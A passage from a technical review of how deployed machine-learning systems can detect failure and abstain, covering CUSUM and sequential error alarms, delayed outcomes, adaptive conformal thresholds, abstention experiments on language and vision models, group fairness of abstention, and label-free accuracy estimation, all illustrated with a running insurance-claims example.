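The variance formula is standard and applies only to plain averages. If rain raises every score by the same amount, an insurer could remove much of the shared noise by subtracting the score of a typical claim that day from each score. But no way of combining the scores can recover a signal when d is 0.

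### Alarms built on outcomes

The insurer therefore needs matured outcomes. The simplest alarm is a moving average of the error rate. If the average covers the last 30 days of matured outcomes, each day of outcomes from after the ruling replaces a day with a 2% error rate with one at 12%, which raises the average by a third of a percentage point. The average passes the gate's limit of 5% on the tenth day of new evidence. A five-day average would pass it on the second day.

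Averages over shorter periods are noisier, and this matters more when there are fewer cases. With 800 decisions a day, five days give 4,000 outcomes, and at a true error rate of 2% the standard deviation of the average is only 0.2 percentage points. A small insurer with 20 decisions a day would have 100 outcomes and a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points, so its average would exceed 5% fairly often by chance.

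An exponentially weighted moving average reduces the weight of older errors gradually, without a sharp cut-off. Gama and colleagues give the formula Zₜ = (1 − λ)Zₜ₋₁ + λeₜ, where eₜ is the newest error and λ is its weight. If the insurer applies the formula to daily error rates with λ = 0.1, the weight of each past day falls by 10% every day, and the average exceeds 5% on the fourth day of new evidence.

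All these averages can miss a small but lasting deterioration. If errors rise from 16 to 24 a day, the error rate is 3%, and an alarm set at 5% should never go off. The cumulative sum procedure, or CUSUM, introduced by Page in 1954, adds up small excesses until the total is strong evidence of a change. The insurer could use it as follows.

1. Start a running total at 0.
2. Each day, take the number of errors among the newly matured outcomes. Subtract the normal number, 16, and an allowance, here 4.
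3. Add the result to the running total. If the total falls below 0, set it to 0.
4. If the total exceeds a limit, here 20, raise an alarm and return the total to 0.

In the following example, the average number of errors rises to about 24 from day 4.

| Day | Errors | Errors minus 20 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | 23 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 15 | −5 | 0 |
| 4 | 25 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 22 | 2 | 7 |
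| 6 | 27 | 7 | 14 |
| 7 | 19 | −1 | 13 |
| 8 | 26 | 6 | 19 |
| 9 | 24 | 4 | 23 (alarm) |

The alarm comes on the sixth day of the deterioration, although no single day has close to 40 errors, the number that makes up 5%. Step 3 stops a long good period from building up credit that would hide a later failure. A smaller allowance or a lower limit would bring the alarm sooner but cause more false alarms. For the larger failure, with 96 errors a day, the running total would rise by 76 on the first day of new evidence and set off the alarm that day.

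Error-based alarms can perform badly on short records. Hinder and colleagues built streams from benchmark data in six blocks of 250 cases, so they knew where each change occurred. They tested several methods, including a nearest-neighbour model with a detector called DDM, which compares the current error rate with the lowest rate so far. On electricity-price data, it flagged the one real change in 96% of runs, but it also raised alarms in an average of 5.4 of the 7 stretches where nothing had changed. An insurer with 800 outcomes a day has far more evidence, but one that monitors a rare type of claim may not.

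### Tests that allow daily checking

Testing for a change every day makes false alarms more likely. Suppose the insurer tests each day's outcomes separately, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time. Over 60 days in which nothing changes, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. Testing the whole record each day as it grows also raises this chance, but more slowly, because each day's record includes all the earlier outcomes.

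Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, solve this problem with a four-part test whose bounds remain valid however often anyone checks the results.

1. Choose a tolerance, such as 3 percentage points, and an acceptable probability δ of ever raising a false alarm.
2. From labelled cases collected before deployment, compute an upper bound U on the normal error rate. This bound may be wrong with probability δ/2.
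3. As outcomes arrive, keep updating a lower bound L on the current error rate. The probability that L is ever too high, at any time, may be at most δ/2.
4. Raise an alarm when L exceeds U plus the tolerance.

If the true error rate has not risen by more than the tolerance, the test can raise an alarm only when at least one of the two bounds is wrong. The chance of that over the whole life of the test is at most δ/2 + δ/2 = δ. The method works for any loss that has a known maximum, but Podkopaev and Ramdas note that financial losses may not have one. It also works when outcomes are delayed, but it cannot use them until they arrive.

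The protection against false alarms makes the test less sensitive. In one of their simulations, with 1,000 labelled cases from before deployment, U was about 2.5 points above the estimated error rate. With a tolerance of 5 points, the error rate therefore had to rise by about 7.5 points before an alarm was likely. The test also needed enough new outcomes to raise L that far. More labelled cases from before deployment would reduce the 2.5-point gap.

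An experiment with handwritten digits shows why it is useful to test for harm and not just for change. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small network on clean images, then fed it blurred, shifted or scribbled-on images and tested whether its error rate had risen by 10 percentage points. Every alteration was visible, but only shifting the digits, arguably the mildest alteration to a person, consistently harmed the network's performance. An alarm for any change would have stopped the model in many cases where it still worked.

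When the data keep changing, their test tracks the average error rate since monitoring began. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses the same kind of average. This average can hide a late failure. If the insurer's error rate is 2% for 300 days and then jumps to 12%, the average takes another 129 days to pass 5%, even without a margin for chance.

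One remedy is to start a new test every day and raise an alarm as soon as any of them does. The chance of ever having a false alarm is then no longer small, but the average time until one is at least 1/δ steps, or 1,000 days with δ = 0.001 and one new test a day. How soon a real failure triggers the alarm depends on its size. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows for a related method that the expected delay is shorter when the model's loss rises more.

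### The price of waiting

Most of the harm from a large failure occurs during the wait for outcomes. If a system acts on 1,000 cases a day and learns each result after 20 days, a 10-point rise in its error rate causes 100 extra errors a day, or 2,000 before the first evidence arrives. No statistical method that relies on these outcomes can prevent those 2,000 errors.

In general, the number of extra errors before an alarm is n × q × (w + m), where n is the number of cases a day on which the system acts, q is the rise in the error rate, w is the number of days it takes for outcomes to arrive, and m is the number of days of evidence the alarm needs. For the insurer after the new ruling, n is 800, q is 0.10, w is 60 and m is 1, which gives 4,880 extra errors. A perfect detector could have prevented only 80 of them, because the other 4,800 come from the wait for outcomes. For the smaller deterioration,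 from 16 errors a day to 24, the CUSUM needed six days of evidence, which gives 8 × 66 = 528 extra errors, 480 of them from the wait.

Delayed outcomes can also carry less information than the same number of independent ones. Two forecasts of 20-day stock returns made on consecutive days share 19 of their 20 days, so their errors tend to be similar. If the correlation between one day's result and the next is φ, and it shrinks by a factor of φ with each further day of separation, the variance of an average over many days is (1 + φ)/(1 − φ) times as large as it would be for independent days. With φ = 0.85 the factor is about 12, so 60 days of results carry about as much information as five independent ones. An alarm that treats them as 60 independent results will close the gate far too often.

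Early signs of the outcome can shorten the wait. For the stock model, Sanderink applies a CUSUM to returns over the first 5 days of each 20-day forecast, which are available 15 days sooner than the full returns. The insurer could count appeals that claimants file within 10 days of a decision. If a quarter of wrong decisions led to an early appeal, the daily number of early appeals would rise from about 4 to about 24, and the insurer would notice after about 11 days and 880 extra errors. But early signs can also change for other reasons. News coverage of the ruling might prompt claimants to appeal sooner, or to appeal against decisions that were right.

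An alarm that depends on appeals detects wrongful refusals but misses wrongful payments, because a claimant who receives money by mistake has no reason to appeal. To detect wrongful payments, the insurer would also need to audit a random sample of payments.

### Thresholds that move with recent errors

Another approach adjusts the per-item threshold in response to recent errors. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) gives a simple rule of this kind for prediction ranges. Suppose the insurer wants its predicted payout ranges to contain the correct amount for 90% of claims. A setting, *a*, controls the width of the range, and lower values give wider ranges. After each outcome, the rule adds γ × (0.1 − miss) to *a*, where miss is 1 if the range did not contain the correct amount and 0 if it did. With γ = 0.005, a miss lowers *a* by 0.0045 and a success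 raises it by 0.0005, so one miss offsets nine successes.

The guarantee follows from adding up these steps. After T outcomes, the total change in a is γ × (0.1T − number of misses). If a falls to 0, the range includes every possible amount and cannot miss. If it rises to 1, the range is empty and always misses. So a stays between −γ and 1 + γ, which keeps the number of misses close to 0.1T. If a starts at 0.1, the miss rate over 10,000 outcomes must be within 1.8 points of 10%. The guarantee requires no assumption about the data, so it holds through storms and court rulings, but it assumes that each outcome is known before the next prediction.

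Applying the same idea to abstention is harder because the system gets no feedback on the answers it withholds. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) addresses this for a language model that either answers a question or says it does not know. Users give a thumbs up or down to the answers they see. In each round, the method draws a confidence threshold at random from a fixed list, favouring thresholds with lower past losses.

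A right answer has a loss of 0, a wrong one a loss of λ/(1 + λ), and declining a loss of (1 + λα)/(1 + λ), where α is the target error rate and λ is the weight on errors. The loss for declining is therefore α + 1/λ times the loss for a wrong answer. With α = 0.05 and λ = 100 this ratio is 0.06, so the loss is equivalent to Chow's rule with c = 0.06. The method pushes the system towards declining any answer with more than a 6% chance of being wrong.

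One response can also update many thresholds at once. If the model answers with a confidence of 0.8, every threshold of 0.8 or lower would have allowed the same answer, so the user's rating applies to all of them. If the model declines, every threshold above its confidence would also have made it decline, and the loss from declining is known without feedback.

Lee and colleagues prove that the number of errors above the permitted share, α, grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, even if an adversary picks the questions. This guarantee is weaker when the system rarely answers. Suppose that after 10,000 questions there are 100 more errors than α permits. The selective risk is 1.25 percentage points above the target if the system answered 8,000 questions, but 20 points above if it answered only 500. A system that never answers counts as meeting the target exactly, so anyone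 who uses such a guarantee should also track coverage.

These guarantees also cover averages over a long period. An insurer could make many errors for two months, then very few during a long cautious period, and still meet its target for the year. With a 60-day wait, the threshold would not begin to move until the first 4,800 extra errors had happened.

A method that moves the threshold blurs the distinction between the threshold and the gate. When there is evidence that the whole model is doing badly, the method declines more cases, starting with those that have the highest uncertainty scores. That helps only if the scores separate the new errors from the correct decisions, and after the ruling they may not. Suppose the 80 extra errors are spread evenly over the 800 decided claims. Tightening the threshold until the system decides only 400 leaves about 40 of them, so the error rate stays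 above 10%. To reach a target of 2%, the method would have to keep tightening until the system decided almost nothing, which would in effect close the gate without anyone having decided to close it.

This gradual closure could also overwhelm the adjusters, who can clear only 250 claims a day. A moving threshold keeps sending claims to them, whereas a gate that closes openly can send the claims to its own fallback. The insurer could avoid the overload by setting a minimum coverage, such as 750 claims a day, and considering whether to close the gate whenever the threshold would take coverage below that minimum.

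A moving threshold can also decline too many claims. If a run of scooter fires causes most of the recent mistakes, the threshold will decline uncertain claims of every type, including many that the model handles well. A rule that sends scooter-fire claims to staff would remove the same mistakes while declining far fewer claims.

### Reopening the gate

Closing the gate can cut off the evidence needed to open it again. Suppose the insurer calculates the error rate only from decisions the system has made, and reopens the gate when the rate falls below 5%. Once the outcomes of those decisions are known, no new ones arrive, so the rate stays at 12% and the gate stays closed for ever, even if a court later reverses the ruling. The rules of Lee and colleagues have the same problem on a single case. When their system declines, the feedback is the same whether the withheld answer was right or wrong.

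Shadow operation avoids this when outcomes do not depend on what the system does. A fund that stops trading on its model's forecasts can still check them against stock prices. The insurer can compare the model's recommendations with the final result of each claim, but some results will be missing. If an adjuster pays a claim the model would have refused, nobody will appeal, so only an audit can show which of them was right. The problem is more serious for lenders, because when the fallback refuses a loan the model would have approved, nobody learns whether the borrower would have repaid.

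In such cases, the system has to make a few decisions to produce evidence. The insurer could let the model decide 50 claims a day for eight days, chosen at random from those it would normally decide, and reopen the gate if it gets no more than 12 of the 400 wrong. If the true error rate is still 5% or more, the chance of passing is less than 5%. If it has returned to 2%, the chance is about 94%. If it is still 12%, the trial produces about 48 errors, 40 more than at the normal 2% rate. Choosing only easy claims would be safer, but would show only that the model can be trusted with easy claims.

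The results of the trial take another 60 days to mature. Even if the insurer repairs the model on the day the gate closes, the gate stays closed for 68 days, and the fallback has to handle nearly 68,000 claims. For most of this time, outcomes from before the closure still arrive, with an error rate of 12%. The insurer should exclude these outcomes when it evaluates the repaired model, along with the results from the old model's good years, because both come from the old model.

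## Experiments on abstaining case by case

If the insurer tightens its threshold so that the system declines to decide 300 claims a day instead of 200, it pays for 100 more reviews, but the error rate on the claims the system still decides should fall. In *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, Doku (2026) works out when a stricter threshold lowers the error rate and tests the answer on film ratings, online shopping and hospital records. Doku's "confidence gate" is a threshold applied to each item, not a switch for the whole system.

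### When a stricter threshold helps

Raising the threshold makes the system decline the band of cases between the old threshold and the new one. If the system was more accurate on that band than on the cases above it, its accuracy on the cases it still decides falls. Doku proves that raising the threshold never lowers accuracy, from any starting point, if and only if no such band exists. For example, suppose the insurer's system makes 16 errors on the 800 claims it decides, and 15 of them are among the 700 claims with the highest confidence. Declining the other 100 claims as well would remove only one error and raise selective risk from 2% to 2.1%.

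Doku acknowledges that this condition essentially requires confidence to mean what it should. The harder question is which scores meet it in practice.

The film-rating test used MovieLens, a set of 100,000 ratings. A model predicted how many stars a user would give a film, and the confidence score came from the number of ratings the model had already seen for that user or film. Doku held out all the ratings by some users, then all the ratings of some films, and then the most recent ratings. The table shows the typical error (root-mean-square error, in stars) on the predictions left after the system declined the least confident ones.

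| Share declined | New users | New films | Later ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.057 | 1.068 | 1.027 |
| 10% | 1.027 | 1.063 | 1.021 |
| 25% | 1.012 | 1.062 | 1.035 |

For new users, the error kept falling as the system declined more predictions. For new films, declining a quarter of the predictions reduced the error by only 0.006 stars. For later ratings, declining 25% left a larger error than declining none or declining 25% at random (1.028).

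Doku's explanation is that counting ratings measures how much data the model has, not whether the data are still relevant. A user with 500 old ratings gets a high confidence score even if their taste has changed since. Other scores did better on the later ratings. When Doku trained five models and declined the predictions on which they disagreed most, the error fell from 1.024 to 1.001. A score based only on the age of the ratings reduced it from 1.027 to 1.018. The failure is therefore largely due to the rating count, so it is weaker evidence against abstaining when conditions change.

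Doku also tried updating the threshold over time. It divided 20,000 later ratings into four blocks and used each block to reset the threshold for the next. With 15% declined, the average error was 1.032 with updating and 1.028 without, and Doku concludes that updating does not help. The whole difference comes from the first block, which had no earlier block to learn from. Over the other three, the two methods were practically equal. This would be expected if the score puts the ratings in the wrong order, since moving a threshold cannot reorder them.

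The other data sets support the theory less than they seem to. On two of the three shopping data sets, the confidence score was the predicted chance of a purchase, and a case counted as a success if the customer bought something. Purchases rose with the score, which shows that the model can predict purchases but not that the score can identify wrong predictions.

A model that assigned patients to care pathways was right on 34.8% of 10,000 hospital admissions. Its accuracy rose to 86.4% on the most confident 8% of cases and 98.6% on the most confident 0.9%. Doku attributes this steady rise to uncertainty from sparse data, but the main evidence for that explanation is the rise itself. The claim that abstention fails when the world changes rests mainly on one data set, as Doku acknowledges.

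### Scoring a language model's reasoning

Many commercial language models do not reveal the probabilities behind their answers, so a threshold needs some other score. *SELFDOUBT* (Pandey, Raghu and Pandey, 2026) derives one from the reasoning that a model writes before its answer.

1. Compile two lists of phrases for each model, one for hedging ("maybe", "not sure") and one for checking ("let me check", "verify"). This takes 90 samples of the model's reasoning, without any marking of right and wrong answers.
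2. Accept every answer whose reasoning contains no hedging.
3. For the rest, divide the number of hedging phrases by the number of checking phrases plus one. Reasoning with three hedges and no checks scores 3, and reasoning with three hedges and two checks scores 1.
4. Convert this ratio and the model's stated confidence to a common scale, by measuring each in standard deviations from its average. Accept the answer if the confidence minus the ratio is at least zero.

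Pandey and colleagues tested seven models on three sets of multiple-choice questions and collected 5,455 answers. About a quarter (1,384) contained no hedging, and 96.1% of those were correct. With both stages, the system answered 70.7% of the questions with 89.7% accuracy, compared with about 80.5% when it answered everything. These figures imply that about 86% of the answers accepted in the second stage were correct, compared with about 58% of the declined ones. The score clearly separates better answers from worse ones, but a selective risk of about 10% would be far too high for the insurer.

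The researchers also examined the 54 unhedged answers that the benchmarks marked wrong. They judged only 8 to be real mistakes and attributed the rest to faulty answer keys, formatting problems or ambiguous questions, so they put the accuracy of unhedged answers at 99.4%. However, they did not recheck the 1,330 answers marked right, some of which may have matched a faulty key, so the 96.1% figure is safer to use.

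Coverage also varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 53.3% of its answers without hedging, and 98.1% of those were correct. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave only seven unhedged answers, four of which were correct. For both models, the method used a summary of the reasoning because the providers do not release the full reasoning.

A more serious weakness is that the score depends on writing style. If a provider trained its model to sound more decisive, it would hedge less and more of its answers would pass the first stage, whether or not they were right. Pandey and colleagues list this as an untested risk.

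### Training a model to abstain

Another approach is to train the model itself to decline. TruthRL, for example, gives a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Models trained this way make fewer errors than the same models with a threshold added afterwards, but the training may also have taught them more right answers.

*Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of declining questions from the effect of changing answers. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 40 wrong. After training, it declines 30 questions, 24 of which it used to get wrong. Of the 70 it still answers, it used to get 16 wrong. It corrects six of those and makes two new mistakes, so it now gets 12 wrong, or 17%. If it had declined the same 30 questions without changing any answers, it would have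 got 16 wrong, or 23%.

In general, selective risk equals r₀/c − A − D(1 − c)/c. Here r₀ is the original error rate, c is coverage, A is the net number of corrected answers as a share of all answers given, and D is the share of declined questions that the original model got wrong. If two methods have the same coverage, only A and D can explain a difference in their selective risk.

Zhang and colleagues compared TruthRL with thresholds on three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. The original model had wrongly answered 84.3% of the questions that TruthRL declined. The figure was 59.5% for a threshold on the average probability of the words in an answer, and 84.6% for a threshold on semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies when the model answers the same question several times. TruthRL was therefore no better than a good threshold at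 choosing what to decline. Its advantage came from better answers, which lowered selective risk by about 5 percentage points.

If so, training a model only to answer correctly and then adding a threshold should work about as well. The researchers tested this, using a small classifier that reads the model's internal state to produce the confidence score. When both systems answered the same share of questions, the combination's average error rate was 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's. It was 5 points lower on Qwen3-8B but 0.3 points higher on the other two models. The safest conclusion is that learning to abstain added little on these tasks.

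The threshold also has the practical advantage that anyone can move it after training. When Zhang and colleagues retrained TruthRL with three different rewards for abstaining, coverage changed by less than 5 points in eight of nine settings.

Stating the threshold in the prompt gives little control either. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, told 12 versions of small open models to answer only if their chance of being right exceeded a given level. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of questions the models declined from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the required chance from 50% to 90% changed the share by less than 1 percentage point.

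### Thresholds set before a change

A threshold with an adequate margin for sampling error can easily meet its target when new cases resemble the held-out cases used to choose it. In *ShiftGuard*, a threshold chosen from 1,000 images with a target error rate of 5% accepted 84.8% of new images, and the system was wrong on 2.05% of those. A harder test is to keep the same threshold after the data change.

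In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested abstention thresholds on language models that choose from a list of options, as a system that routes customer messages might. They set the thresholds for a 10% risk target, using four familiar tasks and two practice shifts. They then tested the models in nine new settings, including unfamiliar tasks, a different mix of correct answers, and reordered or reworded options. They repeated this for three training runs, giving 27 tests for each model.

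The experiments compared two scores. One was the probability of the model's top choice. The other was a learned score that also used the gap between the top two options and the number of options.

| Model and score | Coverage after the change | Average selective risk | Tests above the 10% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, top probability | 43.4% | 16.0% | 15 of 27 |
| Smaller, learned score | 37.9% | 6.4% | 5 of 27 |
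| Larger, top probability | 55.5% | 7.7% | 5 of 27 |
| Larger, learned score | 55.8% | 4.8% | 3 of 27 |

With the learned score, the thresholds mostly worked as hoped, and the systems declined more often as the tasks became harder. The larger model's coverage fell from 89% on familiar tasks to 56% on new ones, so the share of cases sent to the fallback rose fourfold.

But the averages include some severe failures. The smaller model was right only 19% of the time when sorting bank customers' requests into 77 categories. On this task and one other, even the 5% of decisions it was most confident in were wrong 30% to 60% of the time. In a separate test, the researchers removed the correct option from the list, so every possible answer was wrong. The larger model with the learned score declined to act in only 17% of these cases.

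An old threshold still works only if confidence falls along with accuracy, as it did in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026). With 18 frames from each video, a model answered 63.7% of 300 questions and got 9.4% of those wrong. With only 6 frames and almost the same threshold, it answered 53.7% and got 9.3% of those wrong. These rates come from only 18 and 15 errors, so a moderate change in risk could have gone undetected.

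*VX-One* (2026) found the opposite with a security model tested on categories missing from its training data. In five of seven tests, the model's median confidence on the unseen cases was at least 99.9%, and with a fixed threshold it declined almost none of them. Adjusting the threshold would not have helped much, because the confidence scores barely varied.

Some experiments are too small to be conclusive. *CHASE* (Jhawar, Geng and colleagues, 2026) trained a system on simulated videos of pairs of tiny membrane sacs, then used the same threshold to judge whether real pairs were connected. The system answered in 8 of 11 real cases and made no errors, but eight correct answers are still compatible with an error rate of about 30%. Only one of the 11 pairs was disconnected.

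Another option is to choose the threshold again after the change. *TRUST* (2026) applied a breast-screening model to a second collection of scans without retraining it. The study set the threshold on 20% of the new cases and tested it on the other 80%. This is sensible where diagnoses for the new patients are already available, but after a sudden change the insurer would have to wait 60 days for the outcomes it needed.

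### Uneven effects on small groups

Jones and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that a threshold can lower the average error rate while raising it for some people. According to *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), abstention can even reduce accuracy for the groups that already have the lowest accuracy.

Suppose the insurer's model has learned that people without a credit history often submit false claims. Of the 1,000 claims each day, 20 come from recent immigrants, most of whom are honest but have no credit history. The model gets 8 of these 20 wrong. It is very confident when it refuses them, so 6 of the 8 wrong decisions pass the threshold, but only 4 of the 12 right ones do. Among the immigrants' claims that the system decides, the error rate rises from 40% to 60%. For everyone else it falls from 5.3% to 1.3%, and overall selective risk is still 2%.

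*The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) describes a way to measure this in image classifiers. It applies one threshold to all groups, then reports the highest error rate in any group and the coverage gap, which is overall coverage minus the lowest coverage in any group. In the example, the gap is 80% − 50% = 30 points. Both figures are needed because a group's error rate can look low when the system has simply declined nearly all of that group's cases.

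The same method also compares the results with a hypothetical rule that accepts the same numbers of right and wrong decisions overall but chooses them without regard to group. That rule would give an error rate of about 18% on the immigrants' claims. Most of the 60% therefore comes from how the confidence score works on this group's claims, not only from the model's lower accuracy on them.

*Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) found a similar problem in a detector of toxic comments. Declining the 30% of comments on which the detector was least confident cut the overall error rate from 5.35% to 0.75%. In the subgroup labelled "white", the error rate never fell below 14%, no matter how many comments the system declined.

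One proposed remedy is to train the model to do better on the group where it performs worst. When the same researchers tried one such method, group DRO, the overall error rate rose as the system declined more comments, because the model's confidence no longer indicated which answers were right. Improving the model for a small group can therefore make the confidence score that the threshold depends on unreliable.

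Another remedy is a separate threshold for each group. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tested this on science questions grouped by difficulty. Separate thresholds reduced violations of the risk limit from 9–11% to zero, but the share of questions the system answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. If the share of claims the insurer's system decides fell by 30 points, staff would receive 500 claims a day, twice what they can clear. The insurer would also have to know which group each claimant belongs to.

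Small groups can also suffer because the system declines their cases too often. O'Neill and Costello (2026), in *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning*, sorted the people in Adult, a standard data set, into groups with identical values on every recorded variable. They found 37% of non-white people in groups of 25 or fewer, compared with 9% of white people.

A model that accounts for group size is less certain about small groups than large ones, even when their observed fraud rates are the same. Suppose the data contain no fraud in a group of 3 claimants and none in a group of 100. A standard formula for estimating the true rate, (K + 1)/(N + 2) for K cases in a group of N, gives 20% for the first group and about 1% for the second. If the insurer declines whenever the chance of error exceeds 10%, it will decline claims from the small group and pay those from the large one.

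O'Neill and Costello propose a classifier that uses evidence from the broader groups to which a small group belongs. It declines only when the data rule out both answers, for example when exactly half of 100 apparently identical people have the characteristic it is predicting. This avoids many unnecessary refusals to decide cases from small groups. But a small group may differ from the broader ones, and then the classifier will make wrong decisions where one with a confidence threshold would have declined.

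### Whether the system should be running at all

These experiments test which cases a system should act on, but rarely whether it should be acting at all. Saeed and colleagues come closest to testing the latter, because their full system also monitors the stream of cases for changes. When it detects a change, it switches to a stricter threshold if one is available, but it keeps running.

With a 5% risk target, the same system declined nearly every case after the change. In five of six runs it also declined every familiar case, so the result doesn't show that it stopped because it was no longer reliable. The usual reason was that the researchers had too little data to show that any threshold met the target.

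Most of the tests also combine all their cases into a single selective risk. Like any long-run average, this can hide a late failure that should have switched off the whole system.

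## Experiments on pooling case-level uncertainty into a system-level alarm

The insurer could avoid waiting for outcomes by closing the gate whenever the average uncertainty score is high. Theory shows that this can't work when the inputs stay the same, but not how well it works when they change. Researchers have mostly treated this as a problem of estimating accuracy without labels, meaning without the right answer for each case.

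### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

The simplest estimate of a model's error rate is 100% minus its average confidence. If its average confidence on today's claims is 94%, the estimated error rate is 6%. This estimate tends to be too low because neural networks are often overconfident. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposes an alternative called average thresholded confidence (ATC).

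1. Calculate the model's error rate on held-out cases with known answers.
2. Find a confidence level, t, such that the share of held-out cases below t equals that error rate.
3. Count the share of new cases with confidence below t. This is the estimated error rate for the new cases.

Here is an example with ten held-out claims and ten new ones.

| Claims | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Held-out | 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.74, 0.65, 0.55 |
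| New | 0.98, 0.93, 0.88, 0.81, 0.76, 0.69, 0.66, 0.62, 0.58, 0.51 |

Suppose the model got two of the held-out claims wrong, an error rate of 20%. With t set at 0.70, two held-out claims fall below it. Five of the new claims are below 0.70, so the estimated error rate is 50%. Average confidence on the new claims is 74.2%, which gives an estimate of 25.8%. Without the new claims' outcomes, the insurer can't tell which estimate is closer.

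The two held-out claims below 0.70 don't have to be the two the model got wrong. ATC needs only the number of claims below t to match the number of errors, and it assumes the two numbers will still match after the inputs change. Unlike a per-item threshold, t is used for counting and doesn't stop the system from deciding any claim.

Garg and colleagues tested ATC on photographs, satellite images, product reviews and other data. On artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the best version's accuracy estimates were off by an average of 3.9 percentage points, compared with 11.9 for average confidence. It did worse when familiar classes contained unfamiliar members, such as dog breeds absent from the training data. On four such data sets, the average error ranged from 6.6 to 18.3 points.

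No such method can work for every kind of change. Garg and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about the model or the change, we can work out the model's new accuracy only if we can also work out the new relation between inputs and correct answers. Suppose a model pays every claim with a receipt and rejects every claim without one. Of 100 past claims, 50 had receipts and 50 did not. Five of the claims with receipts were false and 15 of those without were valid, so the model got 20 wrong. Now the share of claims without receipts rises from 50% to 70%.

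If this is covariate shift, claims with and without receipts are each as likely to be valid as before. The model gets 10% of the 30 claims with receipts wrong and 30% of the 70 without, which makes 24 errors. The change may instead be label shift, meaning here that fraud has become more common but honest and dishonest claimants are each as likely to have a receipt as before. Then 28 of the 100 claims are valid and 72 are false. Seven of the valid claims have no receipt and nine of the false ones have one, so the model makes 16 errors. The error rate therefore rises under covariate shift and falls under label shift, even though the inputs are identical.

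A common method, which reweights past cases by how frequent similar cases have become, would give 24%. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that this method assumes, as performance estimators commonly do, that only the inputs have changed.

### Where the estimates hold and break

ATC has held up fairly well when the change is in how images are produced. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 197 changes, most of them artificial corruptions, along with seven collections of skin-lesion photographs from other institutions. Its estimates were off by an average of 4.4 points across three tasks, and by 3.5 points with a separate t for each class the model could predict.

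Separate levels for each class help because a model trained mostly on common classes is often overconfident when it predicts a common class and underconfident when it predicts a rare one. But they don't eliminate the error. When Li and colleagues tested a model on images from only its two rarest classes, the estimates were off by an average of 27.0 points with shared settings and 21.7 points with class-specific ones.

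Even an estimate that is off by 3.5 points would be too inaccurate for the insurer, whose gate has to distinguish a normal error rate of 2% from a limit of 5%. The estimates might be more precise on a task with so few errors, but the insurer would have to show that with its own claims data.

Errors are much larger when the model becomes confident in wrong answers. Koebler, Decker and colleagues (2025), in *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention*, rotated handwritten digits a little further at each of 20 steps, until they were upside down. ATC's accuracy estimates were off by an average of 48 points. An upside-down 6 looks like a 9, so a network can be confident and wrong. On gradually corrupted photographs, the average error was under 7 points.

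Koebler and colleagues' own method was off by about 10 points on the rotated digits. It matches the images in each batch with similar ones in the previous batch and carries the labels forward. If two clusters of points change places by rotating half a turn around their midpoint, the last batch looks just like the first, even though the labels have swapped. Comparing only those two batches would not reveal the swap, but the batches in between show the clusters moving. The method therefore works only for gradual change, not for a sudden change such as a court ruling, which leaves no batches in between.

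*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) tested an error-rate estimator that uses the class proportions in the training data as a fixed reference. Most of its estimates were within 10 percentage points of the true error rate, and they were less sensitive than average confidence to changes in the mix of predicted classes. The estimator would presumably do worse if the true class proportions changed a lot.

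The closest parallel to the insurer is a test on about 590,000 financial transactions in Solozobov's *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026). Solozobov inserted artificial changes into the data and simulated waits of 30 to 180 days for the true outcomes. A monitor that combined several signals that don't depend on those outcomes detected every change in the inputs, and every mixed change, in all the periods tested. It missed changes that altered which transactions were fraudulent but left the inputs the same.

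That blind spot is especially serious for fraud because criminals have a reason to make new schemes look like ordinary transactions. Solozobov also points out that confidence-based estimates typically become too optimistic after a concept shift, because earlier recalibration no longer holds.

Solozobov's monitor would also react to harmless changes in the inputs. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues designed an alarm for this problem, based on disagreement between models, in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (2025). They tested it on standard benchmarks and a large set of hospital data, and they report few false alarms under harmless changes.

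### Averaging predicted errors over corrupted images

Sanderink's *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* tests pooled scores directly on CIFAR-10-C, a public dataset containing the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images altered by 19 types of corruption, such as noise and blur, at five levels of severity. This gives 95 batches of 10,000 images, and each batch corresponds to one of the insurer's days.

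Sanderink trained a network on clean photographs, and it classified 93.88% of the clean test images correctly. A second model learned to predict the network's loss on each image from measures that included how unusual the image was. The loss, a form of cross-entropy, penalises confident mistakes more heavily than less confident ones. The original method's measure of unusualness failed numerically during training, so Sanderink replaced it with a simpler one.

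The network's average loss on clean images was 0.458. Sanderink called a batch broken if its average loss was more than twice that, or above 0.916. By this rule, 78 batches were broken and 17 were not.

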